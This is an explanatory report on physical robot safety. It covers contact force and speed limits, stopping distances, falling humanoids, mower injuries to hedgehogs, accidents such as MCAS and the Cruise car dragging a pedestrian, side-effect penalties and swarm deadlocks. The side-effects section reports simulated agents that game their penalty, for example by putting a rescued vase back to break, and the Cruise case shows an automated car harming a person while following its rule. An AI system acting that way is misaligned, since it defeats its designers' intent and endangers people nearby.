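The force limits come partly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. Pain normally begins well before injury, so the limits are meant to be cautious. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force it allows for sustained contact, because tissue tolerates a brief load better. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2021) later calculated limits for all 29 places from impact and pinching tests on more than 100 people.

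### How fast a robot may touch someone

Take a robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms that bumps into someone's chest. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the chest's constants as a sustained force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The force limit for a brief impact is therefore 280 newtons. The reduced mass is (15 × 40) / (15 + 40), or 10.9 kilograms, and so

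v = 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 metres a second.

In a collision at about a third of walking pace, the chest absorbs 1.6 joules and compresses by about 11 millimetres. The MonoRace racing drone had 385 joules of kinetic energy at top speed.

If the person's back is against a wall, the chest cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend using the sustained force limit here and treating the person's mass as infinite, which makes μ equal to m_R. The permitted speed then falls to 0.23 metres a second. The table gives the results of both calculations for other parts of the body, using Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's constants and the same 15-kilogram robot.

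| Body part | Sustained force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit, free to recoil (m/s) | Speed limit, clamped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 40 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.21 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.13 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

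Clamping reduces the permitted speed most for the hand. A free hand is so light that the robot knocks it aside, but if the hand is flat on a table, the permitted speed falls by a factor of ten. Calculations for commercial arms give similar results. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) puts the limit for a clamped hand at 0.13 metres a second for an arm from Universal Robots and 0.16 for one from KUKA. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) uses the higher force limit for brief impacts and gives 0.26 and 0.32 for a hand that cannot recoil.

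The specification also limits pressure, which is force divided by contact area, because the same force hurts more when applied by a narrow edge than by a flat surface. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives a worked example in which the robot touches the chest over one square centimetre. The pressure limit then allows only 240 newtons, less than the 280 in the calculation above, so a robot with an effective mass of 12 kilograms must stay below 0.50 metres a second.

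The speed formula includes only the energy the robot has at contact. A motor that keeps pushing adds more, so even a slow arm can crush someone. The robot therefore also needs a limit on how hard it can press, or a way to detect contact and release the person.

### How far away a robot must stop

Many robots are too heavy or too fast for any contact to be acceptable, so they have to stop before a person reaches them. ISO/TS 15066 calculates the minimum distance by adding up everything that could close the gap before the robot is still:

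S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The example below uses illustrative values for the robot. It moves at 1 metre a second, its safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and its brakes then slow it at a steady rate to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second, the specification's default when nobody measures the person's speed.

| Term | Meaning | Example (m) |
|---|---|---|
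| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes: 1.6 × 0.4 | 0.64 |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake: 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking: ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before a sensor detects it | 0.10 |
| Z_d | Error in the measured position of the person | 0.05 |
| Z_r | Error in the measured position of the robot | 0.01 |
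| S | Minimum distance | 1.05 |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement. Better brakes still help because the person has less time to walk before the robot stops.

A robot can also combine the two approaches by slowing down as someone approaches and stopping only if they come closer. When a person was 0.73 metres away, the robot in *Safe physical HRI* slowed to a speed at which contact would be acceptable. From that lower speed it needed 0.60 metres to stop. It stopped when it came near someone's head, because the specification does not permit contact with the head while the robot is moving.

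Neither formula has a term for the controller's intelligence, so a simple arm and one that runs a large model have the same contact-speed limit if their effective masses are the same. More computation can increase the required separation distance. If the robot in the example had to wait another 0.14 seconds for a slow vision model to process its next image, it and the person would come another 0.37 metres closer together.

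An engineer can calculate the limits on force and distance without knowing how the controller works, and can enforce them with separate sensors and brakes. This is a good reason to use ordinary machine safety methods for small controllers.

However, the calculations require knowing the robot's load, its likely points of contact and the body parts within reach. For an arm that moves identical boxes, an engineer can determine these at installation. A household robot may carry a cushion and then a cast-iron pan, which changes both its effective mass and the shape of the object that could hit someone.

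### Blades, heat and children

Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that the robot safety specialist Roberta Nelson Shea asked at a 2016 safety conference whether a robot with limited force would still be acceptable if it were handling a knife. Applying the chest's pressure limit to a point of one square millimetre would allow a force of only 2.4 newtons, and the robot from the first example could move at about 5 millimetres a second. Even these limits mean little for a knife, because the model treats the body as a spring, and a blade cuts it. Zanella and colleagues similarly note that a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy, but only the needle causes sharp pain.

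The formulas don't account for heat, so a robot holding a soldering iron could meet every limit on force, pressure and speed and still burn someone with a light touch.

The limits are also a poor guide to the safety of children, since the Mainz study tested only adults. Putting a child's weight into the formula, with nothing else changed, allows the robot to move faster. If the effective mass of the chest falls from 40 to 15 kilograms, the permitted speed rises from 0.54 to 0.65 metres a second, because a lighter body recoils more easily. A safe limit for children would need measurements of force and stiffness from children, and deliberately causing them pain to obtain these would be hard to justify.

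Height also affects the risk, because an arm that would touch an adult's chest may be level with a small child's head, where the specification permits no moving contact. Children also run, and if the person in the separation example approached at 3 metres a second instead of 1.6, the minimum distance would grow from 1.05 to 1.61 metres.

### Humanoids that fall

A humanoid robot can fall on someone, unlike a factory arm, which is bolted down. If a robot 1.7 metres tall that weighs 60 kilograms topples like a rigid pole, it releases about 500 joules, and its head hits the floor at about 7 metres a second. That is about 300 times the energy that the chest absorbed in the first example. This is close to a worst case, because a real robot may bend its knees or put out its arms.

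A humanoid that loses power or balance can fall on anyone within about its own height. Limiting its joint speed does little to prevent this, because gravity accelerates the fall. The separation formula doesn't account for it either, because it assumes that a robot stops once its brakes have worked. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, including ways to cope with falls and hardware failures, and that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

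Manufacturers may deploy humanoids before the standards are ready. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to begin working without fences within 18 months. Koetsier describes homes as especially difficult because children and pets move unpredictably and clutter hides objects.

On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges that Figure dismissed several safety concerns because it wanted to bring its robot to market quickly, then fired him for raising them (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He also alleges that he had told executives the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*, 2025).

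Gruendel's complaint, as Futurism recounts it, also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door. If this is accurate, the blow far exceeded the limits above, which allow only 65 newtons for sustained contact with the face. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that the allegations were false. The case appears to have had no ruling or settlement by early December 2026.

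## Harm without a broken part: missing sensors, false readings and unsafe stops

Engineers can use limits on force and distance to work out how gently a robot must touch someone, but these limits don't explain why the robot moved there. Often the controller has not failed. It receives a reading, applies its rule and moves the machine, and someone gets hurt because the reading was incomplete or wrong, or because the designers didn't plan for that situation. Tracing an accident from the reading to the rule to the movement makes it easier to judge whether more computation would have prevented it.

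### Robot mowers and hedgehogs

Hedgehogs look for food on lawns at night, when some owners leave their mowers running. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 models of mower on 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres, from juveniles under 200 grams to adults of about a kilogram. They ran 12 tests per model, 216 in total, with the hedgehog lying with its back to the mower, lying with its belly to the mower, or standing facing it. Each mower normally started three metres away so that it would arrive at full speed with its blades turning.

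None of the mowers changed course before touching a hedgehog, even those with a camera or ultrasonic sensors. Many turned away after nudging it. Others drove on, and in some of these tests the blades stopped because the hedgehog had lifted the front of the machine. In 36 tests, a juvenile was small enough to pass under the blades without visible injury. In the remaining 180, the blades injured the hedgehog 45 times, with wounds ranging from small punctures to a partial decapitation. In those 45 cases the mower had not registered an obstacle, so it kept cutting as it was programmed to do on open grass.

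| Feature | Injuries from mowers with it | Injuries from mowers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Blades that fold away when they hit something hard | 18 of 130 tests (14%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Skid plate that shields the blades | 1 of 38 (3%) | 44 of 142 (31%) |
| Ultrasonic sensors | 5 of 39 (13%) | 40 of 141 (28%) |
| Camera | 3 of 11 (27%) | 42 of 169 (25%) |

Mowers with folding blades or skid plates injured far fewer hedgehogs, and neither feature needs any computation. The only model with a camera did no better than the rest. Every mower with ultrasonic sensors also had folding blades, which may explain why those mowers did better. These comparisons are rough because each model combines several features, and one mower with folding blades still injured the hedgehog in eight of nine tests.

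In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested 19 models of robotic mower and found no clear effect of any technical feature, although only two of the models had fixed blades. One mower turned away before contact, but it drove onto the hedgehog when the researchers repeated the test. They suspect that in the first test it had reacted to something larger in the background, such as their camera. Injuries were most likely for hedgehogs about 7 centimetres tall.

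Dead hedgehogs cannot run away or tense their muscles, so these figures show what happens in a collision, not how often collisions happen. Rasmussen and colleagues propose a standard test with two sizes of dummy hedgehog and 60 trials for each, which a mower would fail if it caused a single injury. These 120 trials would give much stronger evidence than 12 per model, but a mower that passed them all could still have an injury rate of up to about 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

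### Two situations with the same reading

Suppose a mower's sensors give the same reading, "nothing in the way", on open grass and in front of a hedgehog too low for them to detect. The mower should drive on in the first case and stop its blades in the second. Let p be the probability that a hedgehog is there when the mower gets this reading. A mower that always drives on is wrong with probability p, and one that always stops is wrong with probability 1 − p. Any fixed response to the reading is therefore wrong at least min(p, 1 − p) of the time.

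Choosing at random doesn't help. If the mower stops with probability q, its chance of error is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p,

which is a weighted average of 1 − p and p and so cannot be less than the smaller of the two. The amount of computation does not appear anywhere in this argument. A network with a billion parameters would do no better than a single rule if both received only this reading.

The minimum error can be misleadingly small. If a hedgehog is present in one of every 100,000 such readings, a mower that always drives on is right 99.999% of the time but wrong every time there is a hedgehog. Designers therefore also have to consider how bad each mistake is. If p is the probability that a hedgehog is present, c is the harm from a needless stop and C is the harm from an injury, stopping is better when pC > (1 − p)c. In this example, an injury would have to be about 100,000 times as bad as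 a needless stop for stopping to be better. A mower that stopped at every such reading would never cut the lawn, so its designer has good reason to look for a better sensor or a safer blade.

The argument applies only if the readings are the same, including any recent readings the controller has stored. A camera image of a hedgehog usually differs from an image of grass, so better software might have helped the mower with a camera, but it could not have helped a mower whose bump sensor never registered the animal.

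A new sensor can let a robot distinguish situations that previously looked alike to it. heise online's *Mähbot Anthbot R730 umkurvt Igel per Wärmebild und kürzt Kanten mit Trimmer-Arm* (2026) reports on a mower that is supposed to recognise hedgehogs by thermal imaging and steer around them. A warm animal stands out against cool grass at night, so fairly simple software might be enough to detect it. The contrast would probably be weaker on a lawn after a full day of sun.

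### The punctured can at Amazon

On 5 December 2018, bear repellent containing capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, escaped from a 9-ounce can at an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey. According to *OSHA investigates Amazon warehouse bear spray accident that left worker critical* (Nieto-Munoz, 2018), 54 workers had trouble breathing or felt burning in their throats and eyes. Ambulances took 24 of them to hospital. One woman was in critical condition, but officials expected her to recover fully.

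The cause is less clear than many headlines suggested. Township spokespeople first said that the can had fallen off a shelf, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray* (Youn, 2018) quotes their later finding that "an automated machine accidentally punctured" it. Both may be true, since another report in the database describes a machine puncturing the can after it fell. OSHA told NPR that it was investigating, according to KCUR's *Robot Punctures Can Of Bear Repellent At Amazon Warehouse, Sickening Workers* (2018).

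None of these accounts identifies the machine, what its sensors detected or what it was doing at the time. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a machine released an irritant and people breathed it in, but not the earlier part of the sequence. A fault in the machine remains possible, so the case may not belong among accidents without a broken part.

Wired's *Amazon Has a History of Bear Repellent Accidents* (2018) cites public records of a similar earlier accident, in which a robot ran over a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in Texas in 2015. Amazon confirmed the accident but said it had no exact information about the cause.

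Whether more computation would have helped in New Jersey depends on the missing details. If a mobile robot ran over a can on the floor, it may have needed a sensor that could detect small objects. If an arm squeezed the can too hard, a lower grip force or stronger packaging might have helped. Another can ruptured in Indiana in 2018 after someone dropped it, and an Amazon worker there told Wired that the packaging pops open when a person picks it up. Amazon could also keep pressurised cans away from machines, which would require only a label in its stock records. Whatever the cause, a limit on contact with people would not have protected the New Jersey workers, because the spray reached people the machine had not touched.

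### MCAS and a sensor that read too high

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a simple control law, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), acted on false readings. MCAS was not AI in the usual sense. Boeing added it because the aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

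MCAS worked only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. If the measured angle of attack was too high, it moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

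On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the left sensor. The flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. The aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

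A sensor gave a false reading in both accidents, but MCAS did what Boeing designed it to do. A faulty sensor could send MCAS the same reading that a working sensor would send as the plane approached a stall. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), an earlier design also required a high g-force before MCAS would act, but Boeing dropped this condition when it extended the system to lower speeds.

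The corrected software, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, compares the two sensors' readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, it turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight. It also limits MCAS to one activation each time the angle becomes too high. The comparison takes one subtraction, so a shortage of computing power did not cause the original problem.

A little more processing of a single sensor's readings might have helped in the Ethiopian case, since an airliner's angle of attack cannot plausibly jump to 74.5 degrees in under a second. A steady error of 21 degrees is harder to recognise without a second sensor. If two sensors disagree, comparing them does not show which one is wrong, but this matters less on the 737 MAX because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A drone that cannot stay in the air without the measurement would need a third sensor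 or another way to estimate the value.

### Humanoids with their feet off the ground

Engineers often hang humanoid robots from a frame during tests so they cannot fall over. In 2025, videos showed two robots made by the Chinese company Unitree thrashing while suspended. The first video, from May, shows an H1 in a Chinese factory. heise online's *Malfunction* reports that test engineers switched it off before it could injure anyone. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* suggests that the tether may have made the robot respond as if it were falling, but Unitree had not confirmed any explanation.

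The cause is better explained for the July video, which shows a robot belonging to REK, a robot-fighting company in San Francisco, thrashing until the crane holding it fell over. Cix Liv, who runs the company, wrote that his team had run "a full body policy" (a learned controller) "while the feet weren't touching the ground". Futurism identifies the robot as a G1, but Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, calls it an H1 and notes that nobody had independently verified the clip. Liv was there and should know what his team ran, but he had a fighting show to promote, and both outlets raise the possibility of a publicity stunt.

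Laboratory work makes his explanation more credible. *HAFO* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared controllers on humanoids suspended from ropes. The baseline controller treated the rope's normal swing as a loss of balance and made emergency corrections, which caused violent oscillations. A robot standing on the floor can correct a tilt by pushing against the ground, but in the air the same leg movements only make it swing more, and the controller responds with further corrections.

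Dong and colleagues also trained a controller with simulated rope forces that gradually increased. In simulation, its commands changed less abruptly than those of a version without the force training, scoring 0.38 compared with 4.52 (lower is smoother). The average upper-body joint error fell from 1.16 to 0.20 radians. The researchers then ran the new controller on a real G1, which started up safely while hanging from a rope.

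The improvement came from training the controller for the situation it would face. This takes extra computation during training but does not necessarily require a larger network on the robot. REK might have avoided the accident more simply with a check that prevented the walking controller from starting unless the feet were bearing weight. Such a check is easier to apply at start-up than later, when it would have to allow for jumping and for feet that leave the ground during normal walking.

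### The Cruise car and the problem of stopping

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. As it then tried to pull over, it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

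The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, which published the findings in January 2024. The car's software had detected a collision but wrongly classed it as a side impact, and its rule for side impacts was to move out of traffic. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible in one of the car's cameras, but the software did not keep track of her. The car stopped again only because it detected a problem with its wheels.

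A mower with only a bump sensor lacks the information it needs, whereas the Cruise car had the information and lost it during processing. Its software classified the collision as a "side impact", so the car responded to a person underneath it as it would have to a scraped door. Better perception software might have prevented this, and could well have required more computation. But Cruise's cars already had far more computing power than any small robot, and it would also have helped to have a simpler rule that the car stays still after a collision that might involve a person until someone has checked. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software to keep them stationary after similar crashes.

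Cruise's original rule had a reasonable purpose, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another collision or block an ambulance. Staying still is usually better when someone may be trapped under the car, but the car may have to move if it is on fire or on a railway crossing.

An emergency stop works well for a factory arm bolted to the floor behind a fence, because cutting the power and applying the brakes is nearly always safe. But an arm that stops while pressing someone against a wall will keep holding them there, much as the chess robot in Moscow held the boy's finger. Cutting the power to a humanoid or a quadrotor is itself dangerous, because the humanoid may topple and the quadrotor will fall on whatever is below.

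Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback for each situation. A drone with a weak battery might descend slowly, but not over a crowd. A humanoid carrying a pan of hot oil might put the pan down before sitting, if there is a clear surface within reach. Choosing between these options takes some computation and depends on sensors that may have caused the problem. A drone whose camera has failed, for example, cannot use it to find an empty place to land.

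### The knife and the toddler

Some harm happens only after the robot has finished moving. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research laboratory for robot safety, give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. Suppose the robot detects an outstretched hand and follows its rule for handing over an object. It offers the handle, waits for a gentle pull and lets go. The toddler may be injured a minute later.

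Alt and colleagues are right that limits on contact force would not prevent the injury, since the robot never touches the child hard enough to exceed them. But their claim that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact is too sweeping, because risk assessments for machines also consider hazards such as heat, noise and dangerous substances.

More computation would probably help more here than in the other cases. A camera can capture the difference between an adult and a toddler, and a large vision-language model can usually recognise both and has learned that knives are dangerous. But Alt and colleagues cite research in which models recognised a risk in the abstract and still failed to act safely in a particular scene. On IS-Bench, a benchmark they cite, making models reason explicitly about safety made them safer but substantially less capable.

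A designer could instead forbid the robot to hand over knives, but this would make it less useful to an adult who is cooking. The rule also would not stop the robot from putting a knife on a low table while tidying an empty room. Its camera would show the same scene whether or not a toddler was about to walk in, so the robot would need to know who lives in the house or always put knives out of reach.

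### Penalties for side effects

A side effect is a change that a system makes to its surroundings while doing its task and that its objective does not cover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists side effects as one of five research problems and uses a cleaning robot as its running example. If designers reward the robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way, it may knock the vase over because going around would take longer. Robot vacuums have a version of this problem when they run over dog faeces and spread them across the floor. In 2021 iRobot introduced a vacuum that uses a camera and a neural network to recognise and avoid pet waste.

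Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so Amodei and colleagues discussed a general penalty for changing the environment. It would be better to compare the environment with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. If the comparison were with how it looked at the start, the robot might try to undo changes made by people.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explores this difficulty in small simulated grids. In one, an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state took sushi off a conveyor belt that was carrying it to a person waiting to eat it. In another, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. When the penalty compared the outcome with a world in which the agent had never acted, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.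 The researchers avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment and penalising the agent for making other states harder to reach.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalised changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. In simplified form, the agent's new reward for taking action a in state s is

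R(s, a) − λ × average of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

R is the reward for the task, and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i is how much reward the agent could expect for some other goal i after the action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose driving through the vase earns 10 and going around it earns 9. The only other goal is to arrange flowers, which is worth 8 with the vase intact and nothing once it is broken. With λ at 0.25, breaking the vase scores 10 − 0.25 × 8 = 8, so the robot goes around. With λ at 0.1, breaking the vase scores 9.2, so the robot breaks it. If λ is too high, the robot may do nothing at all.

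The method avoided several kinds of side effect in small grids, even when the researchers chose the other goals at random. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested it in SafeLife, a larger simulated world with many moving patterns that an agent can disturb. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that agents with the penalty generally completed their tasks with fewer side effects than ordinary learners. This is encouraging, but SafeLife is much simpler than a kitchen, and its agents cannot injure anyone.

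This kind of penalty adds computation mainly during training, so a small controller could in principle learn from it. Applying it to real robots is harder. Comparing each action with doing nothing makes little sense for a car on a bend, where doing nothing leads to a crash. The penalty may also fail to discourage a robot from handing the knife to the toddler, because doing so barely changes what the robot itself can do later.

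## What can go wrong when many simple machines share a space

A robot that works well alone can get stuck, collide or block a road when others around it run the same rules. Testing one machine does not reveal these failures, and they are hard to predict even if every machine follows a single rule, as a well-known experiment with very simple robots shows.

### Gathering robots with one bit of information

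*Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* (Gauci, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes how scattered robots can gather into one cluster using almost no information. Each robot is a two-wheeled disc about 7 centimetres wide. Its only sensor reads 1 if another robot is directly ahead and 0 otherwise. The robot has no memory, does no arithmetic and sends no messages.

With only two possible readings and no memory, the controller can only choose between two fixed pairs of wheel speeds, so four numbers describe it completely. The best four that the researchers found were

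(−0.7, −1, 1, −1).

The first two numbers are the speeds of the left and right wheels when the sensor detects nothing, and the last two are their speeds when it detects a robot. Each is a fraction of the top speed, 12.8 centimetres a second, and a minus sign means the wheel turns backwards.

| Sensor reading | Left wheel | Right wheel | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no robot ahead) | −0.7 | −1 | Reverses around a circle of radius 14.45 cm, taking about 8 seconds a lap |
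| 1 (robot ahead) | 1 | −1 | Spins clockwise on the spot, at about 1.25 seconds a turn |

Suppose robot A starts with nothing ahead of it. Both wheels turn backwards, the right one faster, so A reverses around a circle while its sensor sweeps the surroundings. When the sensor detects robot B, A spins until B is no longer directly ahead, then reverses again. A now faces a slightly different direction, so the centre of its new circle is closer to B. A's circles gradually shift towards B, even though A never drives towards it.

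If B stands still, geometry gives the size of each shift. Let d be the distance from B to the centre of A's circle, R the radius of that circle and r the radius of B. After A has detected B once, the new distance is

d′ = √(d² − 4Rr).

For these robots, each detection reduces d² by about 214 square centimetres. If d starts at 50 centimetres, A needs ten detections to come within reach of B, which takes at most about 84 seconds.

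This controller came from a search of 194,481 combinations of wheel speeds, each tested in 100 simulations with ten robots. Surprisingly, controllers that drove straight towards a detected robot did worse. The chosen controller also worked in much larger groups, forming a single cluster in every simulation with up to 1,000 robots.

Gauci and colleagues ran 30 trials with 40 real robots, each lasting 15 minutes. All 40 robots gathered in 27 trials, and 39 gathered in each of two others. The remaining trial ended with clusters of 25 and 15, which merged about three minutes after the researchers restarted the robots.

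### How the guarantee failed

Gauci and colleagues also offered a proof that two moving robots would always meet, but for larger groups they had only simulations and experiments. Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021) proved in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* that the controller can fail with any number of robots from four up.

Their counterexample places the robots in pairs (with one group of three if the number is odd), back to back and touching, so that no robot has another ahead of it. Since all the robots follow the same rule, they all try to reverse, and each blocks its partner. None of them moves, so the pairs never come together.

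Real robots escape from this deadlock because their wheels slip and their collisions are never perfectly balanced. In simulations by Daymude and colleagues, the controller coped with small errors, including wrong sensor readings up to 5% of the time, but larger errors kept most runs from finishing within the 300-second limit. Gauci and colleagues had reported good results with error rates of nearly 30%, but their simulations ran for 1,800 seconds. How much error the robots can tolerate therefore depends partly on how long their operator can wait.

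The proof for two robots also had a gap, because it assumed that they would meet once the centres of their circles were close enough. Steinberg and Solovey (2025) point out in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* that two robots can follow each other around the same circle forever without either detecting the other. The original controller failed in 4.24% of 10,000 simulations with two robots.

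Steinberg and Solovey proved that a different controller always works for two robots. Each robot spins on the spot until it detects the other, then drives straight ahead. Gauci and colleagues had already noted that this kind of rule works for two robots, but driving straight ahead did worse in their search with ten.

The main theorem in the 2025 paper covers robots that all use the same controller, with a one-bit sensor and no memory. For every such controller, there is some number of robots and some starting arrangement from which they never gather. The theorem does not rule out a controller that nearly always works, or settle whether one could always gather exactly three robots. It also does not apply to robots that have memory, better sensors or different rules from one another.

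The theorem assumes that sensors are perfect, wheels never slip and robots cannot push one another. Steinberg and Solovey also ran simulations with uneven wheel speeds and less rigid collisions. They started with one robot inside a ring of six to eleven others, which traps it. Under every condition, some runs failed, and failures generally became more common as the ring grew. Noise therefore does not always free the robots. Because these runs began close to a known trap, they do not show how often robots would fall into one by chance.

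Steinberg and Solovey proved that, for some controllers, including the original, an even number of robots (four or more) can fail from random starting positions if the area is large enough. Their lower bound on the probability of failure is tiny and shrinks as the number of robots grows. Such a small chance would hardly matter for gathering toys on a floor, but it would matter more for robots that had to clear an emergency exit, where even the trial that needed three extra minutes would count as a failure.

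### Why checking a team in advance is hard

An engineer who cannot get a guarantee for every starting position might instead check one team in one building. *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (Wareham, 2022) shows that even this can be extremely hard. In its model, robots move one square at a time on a grid, follow the same fixed rules, remember nothing, and sense nearby squares without error. The problem is to determine whether a given team, starting from given positions, will complete its task, which can be as simple as getting one robot to a particular square.

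Wareham proves that this problem is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

In the proof, a team of robots acts as a computer that tests a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. A separate robot represents each variable, and its position shows the variable's current value. Other robots step these values through every combination, as an odometer steps through every number. A final robot moves one square if any combination makes the formula true. Anyone who could quickly predict whether that robot will ever move could also quickly determine whether the formula can be true.

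Fifty variables have about 10¹⁵ combinations, and a simulation that checked a million a second could take 36 years. The robots need no memory because their positions store the information, as the height of the bricks does for the TERMES building robots.

The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and few teams of warehouse robots would resemble the one in the proof. Wareham cautions that the results do not apply directly to real robots, which move continuously, act at different times and make errors. Restrictions on the team or its surroundings may make the problem easy. For example, if robots travel around a one-way loop and always keep a safe distance, an engineer can rule out many collisions without predicting every move.

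A time limit also makes a robot team easier to plan. An engineer can find out whether a team will finish within 10,000 steps by simulating those steps from the planned starting positions. Wareham shows that, with a suitable time limit, a computer can quickly choose one controller from a list for the whole team to use. The choice becomes intractable again if the team must combine two types of controller, so mixing robots from different makers could make a team harder to plan.

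Simulation still tests only the starting positions and conditions that someone thought to include. The theorem is therefore a good reason to design teams that are easy to check, rather than build a complicated team and hope to verify it later.

### Two fires in Ocado's warehouses

The British online grocer Ocado stores goods in dense grids, and robots travel over the top to collect them. On 16 July 2021 a fire broke out at its warehouse in Erith, in south-east London. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between three robots. Nobody was injured, the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the warehouse was operating again two days later.

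Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) reports that about 800 staff left the building and about 100 firefighters attended. It also cites early reports that two robots had collided, although the fire brigade said at the time that it did not know the cause. Ocado's statement does not explain why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire, so it is unclear whether the fault was in their coordination, a sensor or a mechanical part.

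An earlier and much larger fire, at Ocado's warehouse in Andover in February 2019, started with an electric arc while a robot was charging, not with a collision, according to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019). The BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* adds that a fault in the charging unit set the robot's plastic lid alight.

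The smoke detection system failed to detect the fire, and an engineer noticed it about half an hour after it started. Staff tried to put it out themselves and turned the sprinklers off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. They called the fire service about an hour after the fire began. By then it was deep inside a grid that people could not enter. Firefighters from seven services fought it for four days but could not save the building.

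One robot and its charger started the Andover fire, but a layout built for robots made it harder to fight. A traditional warehouse has aisles for forklift trucks, which separate the shelves and give firefighters a way in. Ocado credits fire precautions, many of them introduced after a 2019 safety review, with limiting the damage at Erith. Those precautions did not depend on predicting how the robots would move.

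### Faster work and more minor injuries

Robots can also contribute to injuries without touching anyone or catching fire. In many Amazon warehouses, mobile robots bring shelves to workers, who no longer have to walk long distances to fetch goods. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found that severe injuries were 40% lower with robots, but non-severe injuries were 77% higher.

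In George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries included sprains and repetitive strain, which often led to lighter duties but no time off. The data covered more than 140 US Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

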